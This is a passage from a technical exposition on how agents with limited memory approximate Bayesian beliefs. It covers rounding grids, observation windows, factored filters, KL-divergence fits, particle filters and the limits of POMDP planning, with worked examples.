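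One of their examples shows why. The generator stores its belief on an even grid of 17 points from 0.2 to 0.8 and currently holds 0.7625. Another alarm should raise the belief to 0.780, but the closest grid point is still 0.7625, so the belief stays there as long as the generator keeps producing alarms. The generator gives each of these alarms a probability of 0.71, when the correct value is close to 0.726. The belief is never far off, as follows from the contraction argument. But the probability of a run of alarms is the product of their individual probabilities, and each of these is slightly too low. For a run of 100 alarms, the product is too small by a factor of about 8.5.

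Adding the exact limiting beliefs to the grid fixes this particular run, but Feng and Meng prove that no finite grid can fix all of them. They measure the average error by relative entropy, the expected logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of a sequence and the probability that the generator gives it. The relative entropy of a long sequence is the sum of the relative entropies at each step. A generator with $K$ memory states has at most $K$ different forecasts available at any step, while the correct forecast takes infinitely many values. Let $D_K$ be the mean squared gap between the correct probability of an alarm and the nearest of $K$ values, with those values placed as well as possible. Then

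total relative entropy $\ge 2\,T\,D_K$.

Since $D_K$ is positive for every finite $K$, the total error of any fixed generator grows in proportion to $T$. For the alarm model, Feng and Meng calculate that $D_3$ is at least 0.00122. Over 100 readings, a generator with three memory states therefore has a total error of at least 0.24, so keeping the total error below 0.1 requires at least four states.

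A generator can keep its total error over $T$ steps within a fixed limit $\varepsilon$ by storing its belief more precisely as $T$ grows. Each step's error must then be at most $\varepsilon/T$ on average, which takes about $\log_2 T$ extra bits. If only the total relative entropy matters, half as many extra bits are enough, because relative entropy is proportional to the square of a small error. The table gives Feng and Meng's results for the alarm model with $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

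| Task | Length of the future | States needed, at least | States on the full grid | States the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer any question | any | 6 | 72 | 29 (5 bits) |
| Generate, every sequence accurate | 100 | 6 | 4,590 | 257 (9 bits) |
| Generate, every sequence accurate | 10,000 | 11 | 458,825 | 3,139 (12 bits) |
| Generate, total relative entropy limited | 100 | 4 | 225 | 51 (6 bits) |
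| Generate, total relative entropy limited | 10,000 | 11 | 2,198 | 183 (8 bits) |

The gap between the lower bounds and the constructions is wide. For sequences of 10,000 readings, the best generator might need as few as 11 states or as many as 3,139. Only the logarithmic growth is certain, and its rate is uncertain by a large factor.

The generator can avoid the dependence on $T$ by drawing a hidden regime at random at the start of the simulation, with probabilities given by its stored belief. It then follows the model's rules, so the simulated regime switches with probability 1/5 and alarms occur at the current regime's rate. Because it uses the approximate belief only once, it generates each sequence with exactly the probability that the agent would report for it. This takes 31 memory states for a future of any length: 29 for observing and 2 for the simulated regime. The lower bound doesn't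 apply because the regime is drawn privately at random and the visible output doesn't determine it.

The dependence on $T$ also disappears if the error budget is per symbol rather than a fixed total. Researchers usually judge language models by their average error per token. A recurrent language model generates text by sampling tokens and feeding each one back into a state of fixed size. Feng and Meng's lower bound covers such models when the prompt and the emitted tokens determine the state. A state large enough for a good average score can therefore be too small to keep the total error of a long text within a fixed limit.

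### A count that must stay current

In the alarm model, the influence of old readings fades gradually, so a rough summary of them is enough. Other summaries of the past, such as the number of ones among the last $n$ bits of a stream, depend on an old observation as much as on a new one until the old one drops out. Storing this count takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. But to update it, the agent must add the new bit and subtract the one leaving the window, and it can't tell from the count whether that bit was a 0 or a 1.

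Keeping the count exactly right can take $n$ bits of memory. If we feed the agent $n$ further bits that we already know, the change in its count after each one reveals the bit that left the window, so by the end we can reconstruct the whole original window. The memory state at the start must therefore have contained all of it.

Feng and Meng analyse a source for which this count matters to prediction. Each new bit is a noisy copy of the bit $n$ steps earlier, so the current count determines the probability that the next $n$ bits will all be ones. If the agent may have a root-mean-square error of $E$, well below the natural spread of the count, the best possible memory is of order

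$\dfrac{n}{1+E^2} + \log_2 n$ bits.

For $n = 512$, storing the count takes 10 bits, and storing an exact record of the window takes 512. An agent that always guesses 256 needs no memory and has a typical error of 11.3. With at most 47 bits, an agent can reduce the typical error to 2.5 by dividing the stream into blocks of 99 and storing only the number of ones in each recent block. As a block leaves the window, the agent assumes that its ones were evenly spread. If the error must stay below 2.5 for every possible stream, not just on average, the agent needs at least 102 bits.

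The result depends on the source as well as on the question. If the stream repeated the same $n$ bits forever, the count would never change after the first window, and $n+1$ memory states would be enough to store it exactly.

### Keeping a window of recent history

Many practical controllers keep no belief and act on a window of observations and actions from the last $H$ steps. We can treat this window as an approximate belief by assuming a fixed belief about the state $H$ steps ago and updating it on the window. A full-memory Bayesian would make the same updates but start from the correct older belief. The window is therefore a good substitute if the filter forgets, meaning that two different starting beliefs grow closer as they are updated on the same observations.

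Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, use this idea to bound the cost of a window policy. Their test for forgetting uses the Dobrushin coefficient, which is the smallest overlap between any two rows of a table of probabilities. Let $\delta_T$ be this overlap for the transitions, taking the worst case over all actions, and let $\delta_Q$ be the overlap for the observations. The expected difference between the two beliefs then shrinks at each step by a factor of at most

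$\alpha = (1-\delta_T)(2-\delta_Q)$.

The first factor describes how transitions bring beliefs together, and the second allows for observations that temporarily push them apart. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the gap in performance between the best window policy and the optimal policy shrinks at least as fast as $\alpha^H$. The number of possible windows grows exponentially with $H$, so the number of bits needed to store one grows in proportion to $H$. Memory of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is therefore again enough to keep the error below $\varepsilon$.

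The 2020 result applies only when the agent discounts future costs steeply. Let $\beta$ be the weight of each step's cost relative to the one before. The proof requires $\beta < 1/(4a+1)$, where $a$ measures how sensitively the next belief depends on the current one. Even for $a = 1$ this means that $\beta$ must be below 0.2. The method also matches the exact belief to the nearest belief that a window can produce, which strictly speaking requires knowing the exact belief. Kara and Yüksel (2021), in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs*, remove both restrictions by letting the agent look only at the contents of the window. Once the first window is full, the expected extra cost is at most

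$\dfrac{4\,c_{\max}}{(1-\beta)^2}\,\alpha^H$,

where $c_{\max}$ is the largest possible cost of a single step. They also show that an agent can learn such a policy by trial and error, without knowing the model.

The condition $\alpha < 1$ is hard to meet. The alarm model has $\delta_T = 0.4$ and $\delta_Q = 0.2$, so $\alpha = 0.6 \times 1.8 = 1.08$ and the model narrowly fails, although a window of three readings is already very accurate. In another of Kara and Yüksel's examples, random noise moves the state by about half as much as its predictable motion can. That example meets the condition only if the observation noise is about 20 times the largest possible signal, which makes the observations almost useless.

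Their 2020 experiments confirm that the errors can shrink as the window grows even when the test fails. The agent decides when to repair a machine, using a sensor that is sometimes wrong. With a sensor that is wrong 30% of the time, $\alpha$ is about 1.26. With one that is wrong 1% of the time and a slightly better chance of a successful repair, it is about 1.78. The errors shrink in both cases, and they shrink faster with the more accurate sensor, even though its $\alpha$ is worse.

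Beliefs can converge because the transitions blur the distant past or because the observations reveal the present state clearly enough to make the past irrelevant. More informative observations do not improve $\alpha$. In their later review, Kara and Yüksel describe a complementary test based on the Hilbert distance. It requires that every observation is possible in every state and that every action mixes the states sufficiently. The alarm model passes this test, and the resulting bound holds for every history, not just on average. Observations that reveal the state can also ensure that beliefs converge without any mixing, but the proofs for that case usually don't establish how fast.

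Kim extends the window analysis to continuous states. He measures the error by the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far probability must move to turn one belief into the other. If the filter forgets at an exponential rate, the error of a window of length $H$ is at most proportional to $\rho^H$ for some $\rho < 1$. He tests this in a simulation where an agent pushes an object along a line and observes only its position, with noise. The dynamics are linear, the costs quadratic and the noise Gaussian, so a Kalman filter gives the exact belief. Over 50 runs of 1,000 steps, with windows of 0 to 100 steps, the belief error fell approximately exponentially as the window grew, and the error in the estimated cost was roughly proportional to the belief error.

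In this test the controller always acted on the exact belief, and Kim changed only the belief used to calculate the cost. The experiment measures how well the cost of a given course of action can be estimated from a window. It doesn't measure how much an agent loses by acting on the window. Kim states a bound on that loss, but one step of the proof reverses an inequality, so the proof doesn't establish the bound.

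A window also has to include past actions. Suppose a token is in one of two boxes, a sensor reports its position correctly 90% of the time, and the agent can swap the boxes between readings. Starting from even odds, the agent sees "left" twice. If it didn't swap the boxes, the token is on the left with probability 0.99. If it did, the readings cancel and the probability is 0.5. An agent that remembers only the readings can't tell which belief is correct. In principle it could work out its past actions from the readings that led to them, but some of those readings have left the window.

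### When the filter does not forget

Suppose the regime in the alarm model never switches, so the agent is trying to learn a fixed fact. Then $\kappa = 1$ and the error bound becomes $e_{t+1} \le e_t + \eta$, which allows rounding errors to add up without limit.

Rounding can prevent an agent from learning anything from its evidence. Suppose that an alarm has probability 0.52 in one regime and 0.48 in the other, so that each reading changes the log-odds by only 0.08. If the agent's grid points are 0.2 apart, it rounds back to the same grid point after every reading. It stays at even odds forever, while a full-memory Bayesian eventually becomes almost certain of the regime. If the regime switched with probability 1/5, the same grid would do little harm, because the exact log-odds would never be more than 0.12 from zero.

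Between these cases, the memory requirement rises gradually. In the symmetric two-state model, $\kappa = 1-2r$ when the chance of a switch, $r$, is below 1/2. If the regime switches once in 10,000 steps on average, $1/(1-\kappa)$ is 5,000, so the bound requires the agent to round 5,000 times more finely than the accuracy it wants, which takes about 12 extra bits. The bound is cautious here. Feng and Meng compare how likely a long run of alarms is under each of the two regimes in this weak-evidence model. If the regime never switches, the ratio of these probabilities keeps growing as the run gets longer and reaches about 3,000 after 100 alarms. With one switch in 10,000 steps, the ratio levels off after roughly 100 alarms, although the contraction argument only guarantees this on a scale of thousands of steps.

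Whether a filter forgets can depend on how we measure the difference between beliefs. In the reliable alarm example, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a regime that never switches, two agents start with different beliefs and receive the same readings. Their log-odds always differ by the same amount, so their Hilbert distance never shrinks. But both agents become nearly certain of the true regime, so the ordinary difference between their probabilities goes to zero. A window can therefore still be useful. The majority of the last three readings points to the wrong regime only 2.8% of the time, and longer windows reduce this quickly. With a fixed window, though, the chance of error doesn't keep falling as readings accumulate, as it does for a Bayesian with full memory.

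A window is also a wasteful kind of memory for a fixed fact. In the tiger problem, a small counter is enough to notice a lead of two growls, but a window can miss it. Suppose the last four growls came from the left, right, left and left. If the only earlier growl came from the right, the left has a lead of one and the agent should keep listening. If the earlier growls were one from the left and then one from the right, the lead is two and it should open the right-hand door. An agent that remembers four growls can't distinguish these cases, and longer alternating sequences cause the same problem for any longer window. (A later section covers the best use of a finite memory for learning a fixed fact.)

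When transitions are deterministic, the state can keep changing while some fact about it stays fixed. If the regime switches at every step, for example, whether the high-alarm regime falls on even or odd steps is fixed from the start. Any deterministic rule that sends different states to different states preserves the agent's uncertainty. A rule that sends every state to the same one makes all earlier information irrelevant. Even if some transitions have zero probability, beliefs still move closer together over blocks of a fixed number of steps, provided that every state can reach every other in that many steps and every symbol is possible in every state.

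An agent's own actions can also stop it from getting new information. Suppose the agent in the tiger problem can wait, which reveals nothing and leaves the tiger where it is. One agent has heard a growl and believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, while another has heard nothing and is at even odds. These beliefs should stay the same however long the agents wait. But if the first agent remembers only a fixed window of recent steps, it returns to even odds once the growl drops out, which happens with any fixed window if the agent waits long enough. An agent that stores how many more growls it has heard on the left than on the right keeps the information while it waits.

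For this reason, Kara and Yüksel's $\alpha$ uses the worst available action. A single action that moves the states one-to-one makes $\delta_T = 0$ and $\alpha$ at least 1, even if a sensible agent would rarely choose it. Waiting is much less of a problem when the hidden state changes. In the original alarm model, when an agent stops listening, the gap between its belief and even odds is multiplied by 0.6 at each step. After ten steps, less than 1% of the gap is left, so the exact belief has also lost almost all the information that the window has dropped.

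## How each way of compressing a belief distorts it

The error bounds in the previous section limit how far a stored belief can differ from the exact one, but they do not determine whether the agent is too confident or too cautious. That depends on how the agent compresses the belief. It can give several beliefs the same memory state, treat parts of the environment as independent, fit a simpler distribution to the belief, or keep a random sample from it.

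### Merging beliefs

Suppose two equally common histories lead to the same memory state. A Bayesian with full memory would assign probability 0.9 to the machine being in the high-alarm regime after the first history and 0.6 after the second. An agent that can't tell the histories apart has to report one number for both. The best report is 0.75, because the machine is in the high-alarm regime in 75% of these cases. If the first history were three times as common as the second, the best report would be 0.825.

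The same reasoning works for any memory. Let $H$ be 1 if the regime is high and 0 otherwise, let $P$ be the exact belief that it is high, and let $M$ be the memory state. The best report is the average exact belief given the memory state, $R = E[P \mid M]$. The exact belief is itself an average, $P = E[H \mid \text{history}]$, and the agent computes $M$ from the history alone. The law of total expectation then gives

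$R = E\big[\,E[H \mid \text{history}]\,\big|\,M\,\big] = E[H \mid M] = \Pr(H = 1 \mid M)$.

So whenever the agent reports 0.75, the regime really is high 75% of the time. An agent whose reports match frequencies in this way is calibrated. The law of total variance shows what it has lost:

$\mathrm{Var}(P) = \mathrm{Var}(R) + E[\mathrm{Var}(P \mid M)]$.

The last term is the average spread of the exact beliefs that share a memory state. It is zero only if the memory state determines the exact belief. Otherwise, the reports vary less than the exact beliefs do. In the example, both beliefs lie 0.15 from the report, so the spread is 0.15², or 0.0225.

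Feng and Meng use a related identity to separate two sources of error. An agent's expected squared error is the spread within its memory states plus the squared distance between its report and the best one. They prove a similar identity for relative entropy. In the example, merging the two beliefs adds 0.063 nats of error, and reporting 0.9 instead of 0.75 would add another 0.092. The agent needs a better memory to remove the first error, but it can remove the second by using the same memory better.

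The report of 0.75 is unbiased relative to actual frequencies. Its errors relative to the full-memory Bayesian also cancel if we group cases by the agent's report, as they did in the first section for the agent that remembered only the latest alarm reading. But they don't cancel if we group cases by the exact belief, because the agent always reports 0.75, which is too low when the exact belief is 0.9 and too high when it is 0.6. In general, the best-fitting line for predicting the report $R$ from the exact belief $P$ has slope $\mathrm{Var}(R)/\mathrm{Var}(P)$, which is at most 1, so the reports lie closer to the overall average than the exact beliefs do. For the agent with one reading, compared with a Bayesian who used two, the slope is 0.0576/0.0608, or about 0.95.

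The reports are less extreme only on average, and an individual report can still be too confident. When the exact belief is 0.6, for example, the agent reports 0.75.

Calibration survives a new observation if the agent applies Bayes' rule to its report. Suppose the regime never switches and an alarm sounds, with the usual probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The exact beliefs rise from 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.988 and 0.931, and the agent's belief rises from 0.75 to 0.964. This is slightly above the midpoint of the two exact beliefs, as it should be, because an alarm is more likely after the first history (0.82) than after the second (0.58), so hearing one makes the first history more probable. The agent still can't tell the two histories apart because, as Feng and Meng point out, histories that share a memory state will share one after any common continuation.

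An agent loses calibration if it gives the wrong weights to the histories that share a memory state. Rounding to a fixed grid has this effect when a grid point differs from the average of the beliefs that round to it. In the previous section's generator example, the belief held at 0.7625 during a run of alarms was always too low, and a slightly different grid would have made it too high. The correct weights can also change with the agent's policy. If new behaviour makes the 0.6 history rarer, a report of 0.75 becomes too low, even though the memory states and the environment's rules have not changed.

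### Storing parts of the state as if they were independent

With many hidden variables, even listing the probabilities takes too much memory. A belief about ten binary variables consists of 1,023 independent numbers. Two separate beliefs, each about five of the variables, need only 31 numbers each, or 62 in total. *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 1998) proposed storing such separate beliefs and multiplying them together whenever the agent needs a joint probability.

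At each step, the agent applies the exact transition and observation rules to this product. The result generally contains correlations between the groups, which the agent discards by storing only the probabilities within each group. This loss is hard to avoid, because even when each variable directly influences only a few others, all the variables usually become correlated within a few steps. Discarding the correlations doesn't change the probabilities within any group at that step. Errors in those probabilities appear only later, when a transition or observation involves several groups.

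Boyen and Koller prove that these errors stay bounded, for much the same reason as the rounding errors in the previous section. They measure the error by relative entropy. Each transition multiplies it by at most $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the overlap that the previous section called $\delta_T$, and observations don't increase it on average. If discarding correlations adds at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, the relative entropy, averaged over observation sequences, never exceeds $\varepsilon/\gamma$. After an unlikely sequence the error can be much larger, although later transitions shrink it again.

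For a large system, $\gamma$ can be tiny. Suppose ten binary variables each flip independently with probability 0.05. The overlap is 0.1 for a single variable but at most 0.00032 for all ten, because two opposite states can reach a common state only if at least five variables flip in one of them. Boyen and Koller show that the error still shrinks at the single-variable rate if the approximate belief treats the variables as independent, however correlated the exact belief is. If groups of variables interact, with each group depending on at most $r$ groups and influencing at most $q$, the rate becomes $(\gamma/r)^q$.

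One test of the method used a ten-variable model of freeway traffic. With two loosely connected groups of five, an update took 0.11 seconds instead of 1.72, and the error, measured as relative entropy, averaged 0.0006 over eight runs. Splitting these into four smaller groups raised the error to 0.015. Three groups chosen without regard to which variables interact gave an error of 0.13. The theory predicted that the two groups of five would do well and the arbitrary groups badly, but its guarantees were extremely loose. For the groups of five, the guaranteed rate was $4\times10^{-8}$, which allows a total error 25 million times the error of a single step.

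The bound does not show which way a belief is distorted, but a small example shows how ignoring a correlation can make an agent overconfident. The example is adapted from *Divergence measures and message passing* (Minka, 2005). Two machines share a switch, so they are always in the same regime, which never changes here. The evidence so far favours the high-alarm regime by 3 to 1. The exact belief gives probability 3/4 to both machines being high and 1/4 to both being low. An agent that stores a separate belief for each machine keeps the correct probability of 3/4 for each, but multiplying them gives 9/16 for both high, 1/16 for both low, and 6/16 for one of each.

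Now a technician confirms that the machines are in the same regime. A full-memory Bayesian already knew this and stays at 0.75. The agent rules out the mixed cases, which leaves odds of 9 to 1, so its probability of the high-alarm regime rises to 0.9. It has counted the original evidence once for each machine. If it separates the beliefs again and the technician repeats the report, the odds become 81 to 1, and the agent is almost 99% sure, although the original evidence justified odds of only 3 to 1. Murphy and Weiss (2001) relate Boyen and Koller's method to loopy belief propagation, in which variables exchange messages in a network with loops. There too, evidence can return around a loop and be counted again as if it were new.

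Dropping the correlation can also make the agent too cautious. Suppose that instead of the technician's report, the agent gets another 3-to-1 piece of evidence, this time from the first machine's sensor. The exact probability rises to 0.9 for both machines. The agent raises its probability to 0.9 for the first machine but leaves the second at 0.75, because it no longer remembers that they share a switch.

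The sign of the correlation matters as well. If we ask how many of the machines are in the high-alarm regime, the exact variance is 0.75 and the agent's is 0.375, so it is too sure of the number. If the switch always put the machines in opposite regimes, exactly one would be high and the true variance would be zero. The agent would still compute 0.375 and would be too unsure. (A later section covers a case in which ignoring a correlation is the best use of a limited memory.)

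### Fitting a simpler distribution

An agent can also replace its belief with the closest distribution of some simple form, such as a bell curve, and store only the mean and variance. Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, offers two meanings of "closest". For an exact belief $p$ and an approximation $q$, these are

$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = E_p\!\left[\log\dfrac{p}{q}\right]$ (forward) and $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = E_q\!\left[\log\dfrac{q}{p}\right]$ (reverse).

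The forward divergence is large if something likely under $p$ has almost no probability under $q$, and the reverse divergence is large if $q$ gives substantial probability to something that has almost none under $p$.

Suppose an object is equally likely to be near −3 or near 3 on a line, and the belief is a bell curve with standard deviation 1 around each point. Two candidate approximations score as follows, in nats:

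| Approximation | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Wide: mean 0, standard deviation 3.16 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Narrow: mean 3, standard deviation 1 | 8.3 | 0.69 |

The wide curve is the best forward fit. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) calls forward fits "mean-seeking" because the best Gaussian has the same mean and variance as the exact belief. Matching the mean and variance, called moment matching, makes the agent too uncertain overall, since a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with its mean and variance. It also puts too much probability near the centre. The agent believes that the object is within distance 1 of the centre with probability 25%, when the correct figure is about 2%.

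The best reverse fit is almost exactly the narrow curve, or its mirror image centred at −3. An agent that stores the narrow curve gives the negative side a probability of about 0.1% instead of 50%. If it later got evidence only about which side the object was on, that evidence would have to favour the negative side by about 740 to 1 to bring the agent back to even odds.

Reverse fits are common anyway because they are easier to compute. *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* (2024) notes that estimating the forward divergence requires samples from $p$, which are usually hard to get. Variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution by optimisation, therefore mostly uses the reverse divergence. A filter can sometimes use a forward fit, because it only has to fit the result of a single update to a simple belief. Boyen and Koller's method is a forward fit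 of this kind, because among all beliefs that treat the groups as independent, the one with the correct probabilities within each group has the smallest forward divergence.

Minka shows that a reverse fit to the two machines on the shared switch gives probability 1 to both being high. If each machine had some chance of being in either regime, a product of separate beliefs would give some probability to one being high and the other low. The exact belief rules this out, so the reverse divergence would be infinite. The agent goes from 75% to certainty only because it added a second variable that contains no new information.

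Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, prove a general version of this result for continuous variables. If two peaks are far enough apart along at least two coordinates, every best reverse fit that treats the coordinates as independent puts almost all its probability on one peak. If the peaks don't overlap and each is a product of independent parts, the fit goes to the heavier peak, even if the split is 51% to 49%. A small change in the evidence can then move the agent's entire belief from one peak to the other.

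How well a product of separate beliefs about each coordinate fits depends on the choice of coordinates. If the peaks lie at (−3, −3) and (3, 3), a product that covers both also has to cover (−3, 3) and (3, −3). After a rotation by 45 degrees, the peaks differ along only one coordinate, and a product can represent both exactly. Sheng and colleagues propose choosing the rotation along with the fit. When the family of approximations can represent both peaks, the optimisation can also cause collapse. *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (2026) shows that, for a two-peaked Gaussian mixture, starting with a flattened target and gradually sharpening it on a suitable schedule avoids the collapse. Annealing doesn't help an agent that can store only one bell curve.

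Even when a belief has a single peak, the direction of the error depends on the question. Suppose an agent has a Gaussian belief about two quantities, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The best reverse fit without the correlation gives each quantity a variance of 0.19, which is the variance it would have if the agent knew the other quantity, and its entropy is 0.83 nats too low. The forward fit gets both variances right, but its entropy is 0.83 nats too high. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, prove that no approximation without the correlations can get both the variances and the entropy right. If every variance is correct, the determinant of the covariance matrix, which sets a Gaussian's entropy, must be too large.

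They also prove that for Gaussian beliefs, reverse fits never give larger variances than forward fits. They tested this and similar rankings of other divergences on six distributions, five of them non-Gaussian. The predicted order held for the variances in three of the six and for the entropies in all six. The claim that reverse fits are too certain is therefore safer for the belief as a whole than for each variable in it.

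The effect can be severe for an agent that reconstructs a long history. Turner, Berkes and Sahani analyse reverse fits that treat the hidden states at different times as independent in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time-series models*. Suppose each state is 0.9 times the last one plus noise with variance 0.19, which gives a long-run variance of 1. If the observations are uninformative, the exact variance of each state is 1, but the fit gives about 0.105 because it treats the neighbouring states as if they were known. As the correlation between successive states approaches 1, the fitted variance approaches zero, so the agent becomes more certain as the approximation gets worse.

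Such fits can also distort what an agent learns about its environment's rules. In a small linear model, Turner and colleagues find that every approximation they test underestimates how strongly each state depends on the last. A fit underestimates observation noise if it ignores correlations over time and overestimates it if it ignores correlations between the two hidden components. Ignoring both can give the best of the three estimates because the errors partly cancel.

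Forward fits don't usually understate uncertainty, but *Markovian Score Climbing* (2020) reports that they too can do so if the optimisation relies on biased gradient estimates.

### Keeping a random sample

A particle filter represents a belief by a collection of guesses about the hidden state, called particles. If the regime is high in 74 of 100 particles, the agent gives the high regime a probability of 0.74. At each step, the agent moves every particle at random according to the transition probabilities and weights it by how well it predicts the new observation. The agent then draws a new set of particles from the old one, choosing each with probability proportional to its weight. Boyen and Koller write that an early method of this sort, by Kanazawa, Koller and Russell, represents the belief "very naively as a set of weighted samples".

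This redrawing can eliminate rare hypotheses. A hypothesis with probability $p$ gets none of $N$ independent draws with probability $(1-p)^N$, which is about 37% when $p$ is 1% and there are 100 particles. If the hypothesis concerns a fixed fact, it can't come back, because each new particle is a copy of an old one. If later evidence favours the lost hypothesis by 1,000 to 1, a full-memory Bayesian's probability rises from 1% to 91%, while the particle filter's stays at zero.

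The same thing can happen to common hypotheses, but more slowly. Suppose the regime never switches, the observations are uninformative, and the agent redraws 100 particles at every step, starting from an even split. The exact belief stays at 0.5, but the share $f$ of particles in the high-alarm regime drifts at random until it reaches 0 or 1. The expected value of $f(1-f)$ falls by a factor of $1-1/N$ with each redraw, and after 500 redraws about 99% of such filters assign probability 1 to one regime. Practical filters reduce this drift by redrawing only when the weights have become very uneven.

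Half of these filters become certain that the regime is high and half that it is low, so their average belief is still 0.5. Sampling error therefore works in the opposite way to merging. If the particle estimate $F$ has the exact belief $P$ as its average after each history, then

$\mathrm{Var}(F) = \mathrm{Var}(P) + E[\mathrm{Var}(F \mid \text{history})]$,

and the estimates vary more than the exact beliefs. Now the errors cancel when we group cases by the exact belief, and they have a direction when we group them by the report. A report of 0 can only be too low and a report of 1 can only be too high. (With informative observations, the average is only approximately right, because the agent has to rescale the weights, but this error shrinks as the number of particles grows.)

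A rare hypothesis that survives a redraw can get too much probability. With 100 equally weighted particles, the smallest positive probability is 1%. A hypothesis with an exact probability of 0.1% usually gets no particles, but about 10% of the time it gets at least one, which makes its probability at least ten times too high.

A particle filter recovers lost hypotheses easily if the hidden state changes often. In the original alarm model, each particle switches regime with probability 1/5, so even if all 100 particles agree, some will almost certainly switch at the next step. If the regime switches once in 10,000 steps, the first particle takes about 100 steps on average to switch. Adding random changes to the particles speeds this up, but too many changes make the agent less certain than the evidence warrants.

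### Choosing the direction of error

An agent can sometimes choose whether its stored belief errs high or low. In the alarm model, a higher belief before a reading always leads to a higher belief after it. The stored belief therefore never exceeds the exact one if the agent always rounds down, and never falls below it if the agent always rounds up. An agent that keeps both versions knows that the exact belief lies between them.

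*Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (Krishnamurthy, 2015) extends this idea to models with more states, under conditions that ensure the filter preserves an ordering of beliefs. These conditions make it possible to build simplified filters that provably stay below or above the exact belief in that ordering. An operator who fears missed failures more than false alarms could use the upper bound.

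The table compares each method with the full-memory Bayesian.

| Method | Typical direction of error | When the direction changes |
|---|---|---|
| Merging beliefs and reporting the average | Closer to the overall average than the exact belief | A single report can be too extreme; outdated weights can push reports either way |
| Rounding to a grid | None in general | Always rounding down or up can fix the direction if the filter preserves the order of beliefs |
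| Storing parts separately | Too confident when later evidence links positively correlated parts | Too cautious when evidence about one part should also change another, or about totals of negatively correlated parts |
| Matching the mean and variance with a bell curve | Too uncertain overall, with too much probability between peaks | Can understate uncertainty if the optimisation uses biased gradients |
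| Reverse KL fit | Too certain, often with only one peak | Collapse can disappear if the family can represent every peak and the optimisation finds them; single variances can depart from the Gaussian pattern |
| Particle filter | Too extreme, with rare hypotheses missing | A rare hypothesis that survives can get too much probability; frequent state changes restore lost ones |

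## Choosing actions when the belief is only approximate

A distorted belief reduces an agent's reward only if it leads to a worse action. Whether it does depends on the value of each belief to the agent and the best action under that belief.

### The value of a belief

The value of a belief is the largest expected total reward that an agent holding it can get. The tiger problem has two hidden states and three actions, so we can work out its values by hand. Let $p$ be the probability that the tiger is behind the left-hand door. With one action left, the expected payoffs are

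$-1$ for listening, $110p-100$ for opening the right-hand door, and $10-110p$ for opening the left-hand door.

Each payoff is a straight line in $p$, because it is an average over the two states weighted by the belief. The value is the highest of the three lines. It is −1 between $p=0.1$ and $p=0.9$, where listening is best, and rises to 10 at either end.

Longer plans work the same way. A plan fixes the first action and then a further action for every possible observation. It has one expected reward if the tiger is on the left and another if it is on the right, so its expected reward is again a straight line in $p$. In general, the value with $n$ steps left is

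$V_n(b) = \max_{\alpha}\,\sum_s b(s)\,\alpha(s)$,

where each plan contributes one list $\alpha$ of expected rewards, with one entry per hidden state. Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, credits this result to Edward Sondik. The highest of several straight lines is always convex, which means that it never rises above the chord between two of its points.

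Convexity means that free information never lowers expected value. If an agent at even odds with one action left learns where the tiger is, its value rises from −1 to 10. If the information were useless, the agent could ignore it and lose nothing.

The number of possible plans grows rapidly with their length. The tiger problem has 3 plans of one step, 27 of two steps, 2,187 of three and more than 14 million of four. Most plans are never the best choice, whatever the belief, and only five of the two-step plans are ever best. But Hauskrecht notes that identifying the useful plans is itself intractable in general.

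The rest of this section uses an endless version of the tiger problem. Opening a door starts a new game with the tiger placed at random, and each step's reward counts 0.75 times as much as the one before. The best policy is still to wait for a lead of two growls. It gives these values:

| Lead in growls | Probability of the likelier side | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.93 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 3.91 |
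| 2 | 0.97 | 8.13 |
| (certainty) | 1 | 11.45 |

### What no algorithm can decide

Hauskrecht reports a 1999 result by Madani, Hanks and Condon that no algorithm can decide, for every infinite-horizon POMDP with discounted rewards, whether some policy earns more than a given amount.

The problem can be undecidable even for a single small system. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, constructs one with seven hidden states and at most six actions. The agent observes nothing and looks for a finite sequence of actions that ends in a target state with probability greater than 1/7. Only the starting belief varies, yet no algorithm can decide for every starting belief whether such a sequence exists.

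It is undecidable whether any sequence of actions raises the target state's probability above 1/7, even by a minute amount, but an agent that only needs the best achievable probability to within 0.001 can still compute it. Each of Rote's actions leaves the uniform belief unchanged and moves every other belief closer to it, so after a long sequence the target state has a probability of almost exactly 1/7, whatever the agent did. The agent therefore only has to check the finitely many sequences too short to have brought the probability that close to 1/7.

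Discounting makes approximation possible for a similar reason. If each reward is between 0 and 1 and counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the total is at most 10, and everything after the first 50 steps adds at most about 0.05, so an agent can plan for 50 steps and ignore the rest. Hauskrecht also gives a test for when to stop planning. If looking one step further ahead changes no belief's value by more than $\varepsilon$, the new values are within $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the correct ones, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. An algorithm can make the range that contains the optimal value as narrow as required by planning further ahead. But if the optimum exactly equals the amount in question, the range always includes that amount and the algorithm never reaches an answer.

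Without discounting, even a rough answer can be impossible to compute. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) cites a proof of this for agents that observe nothing. Even if we know that either some plan succeeds with probability at least 99% or every plan succeeds with probability at most 1%, no algorithm can always determine which is true.

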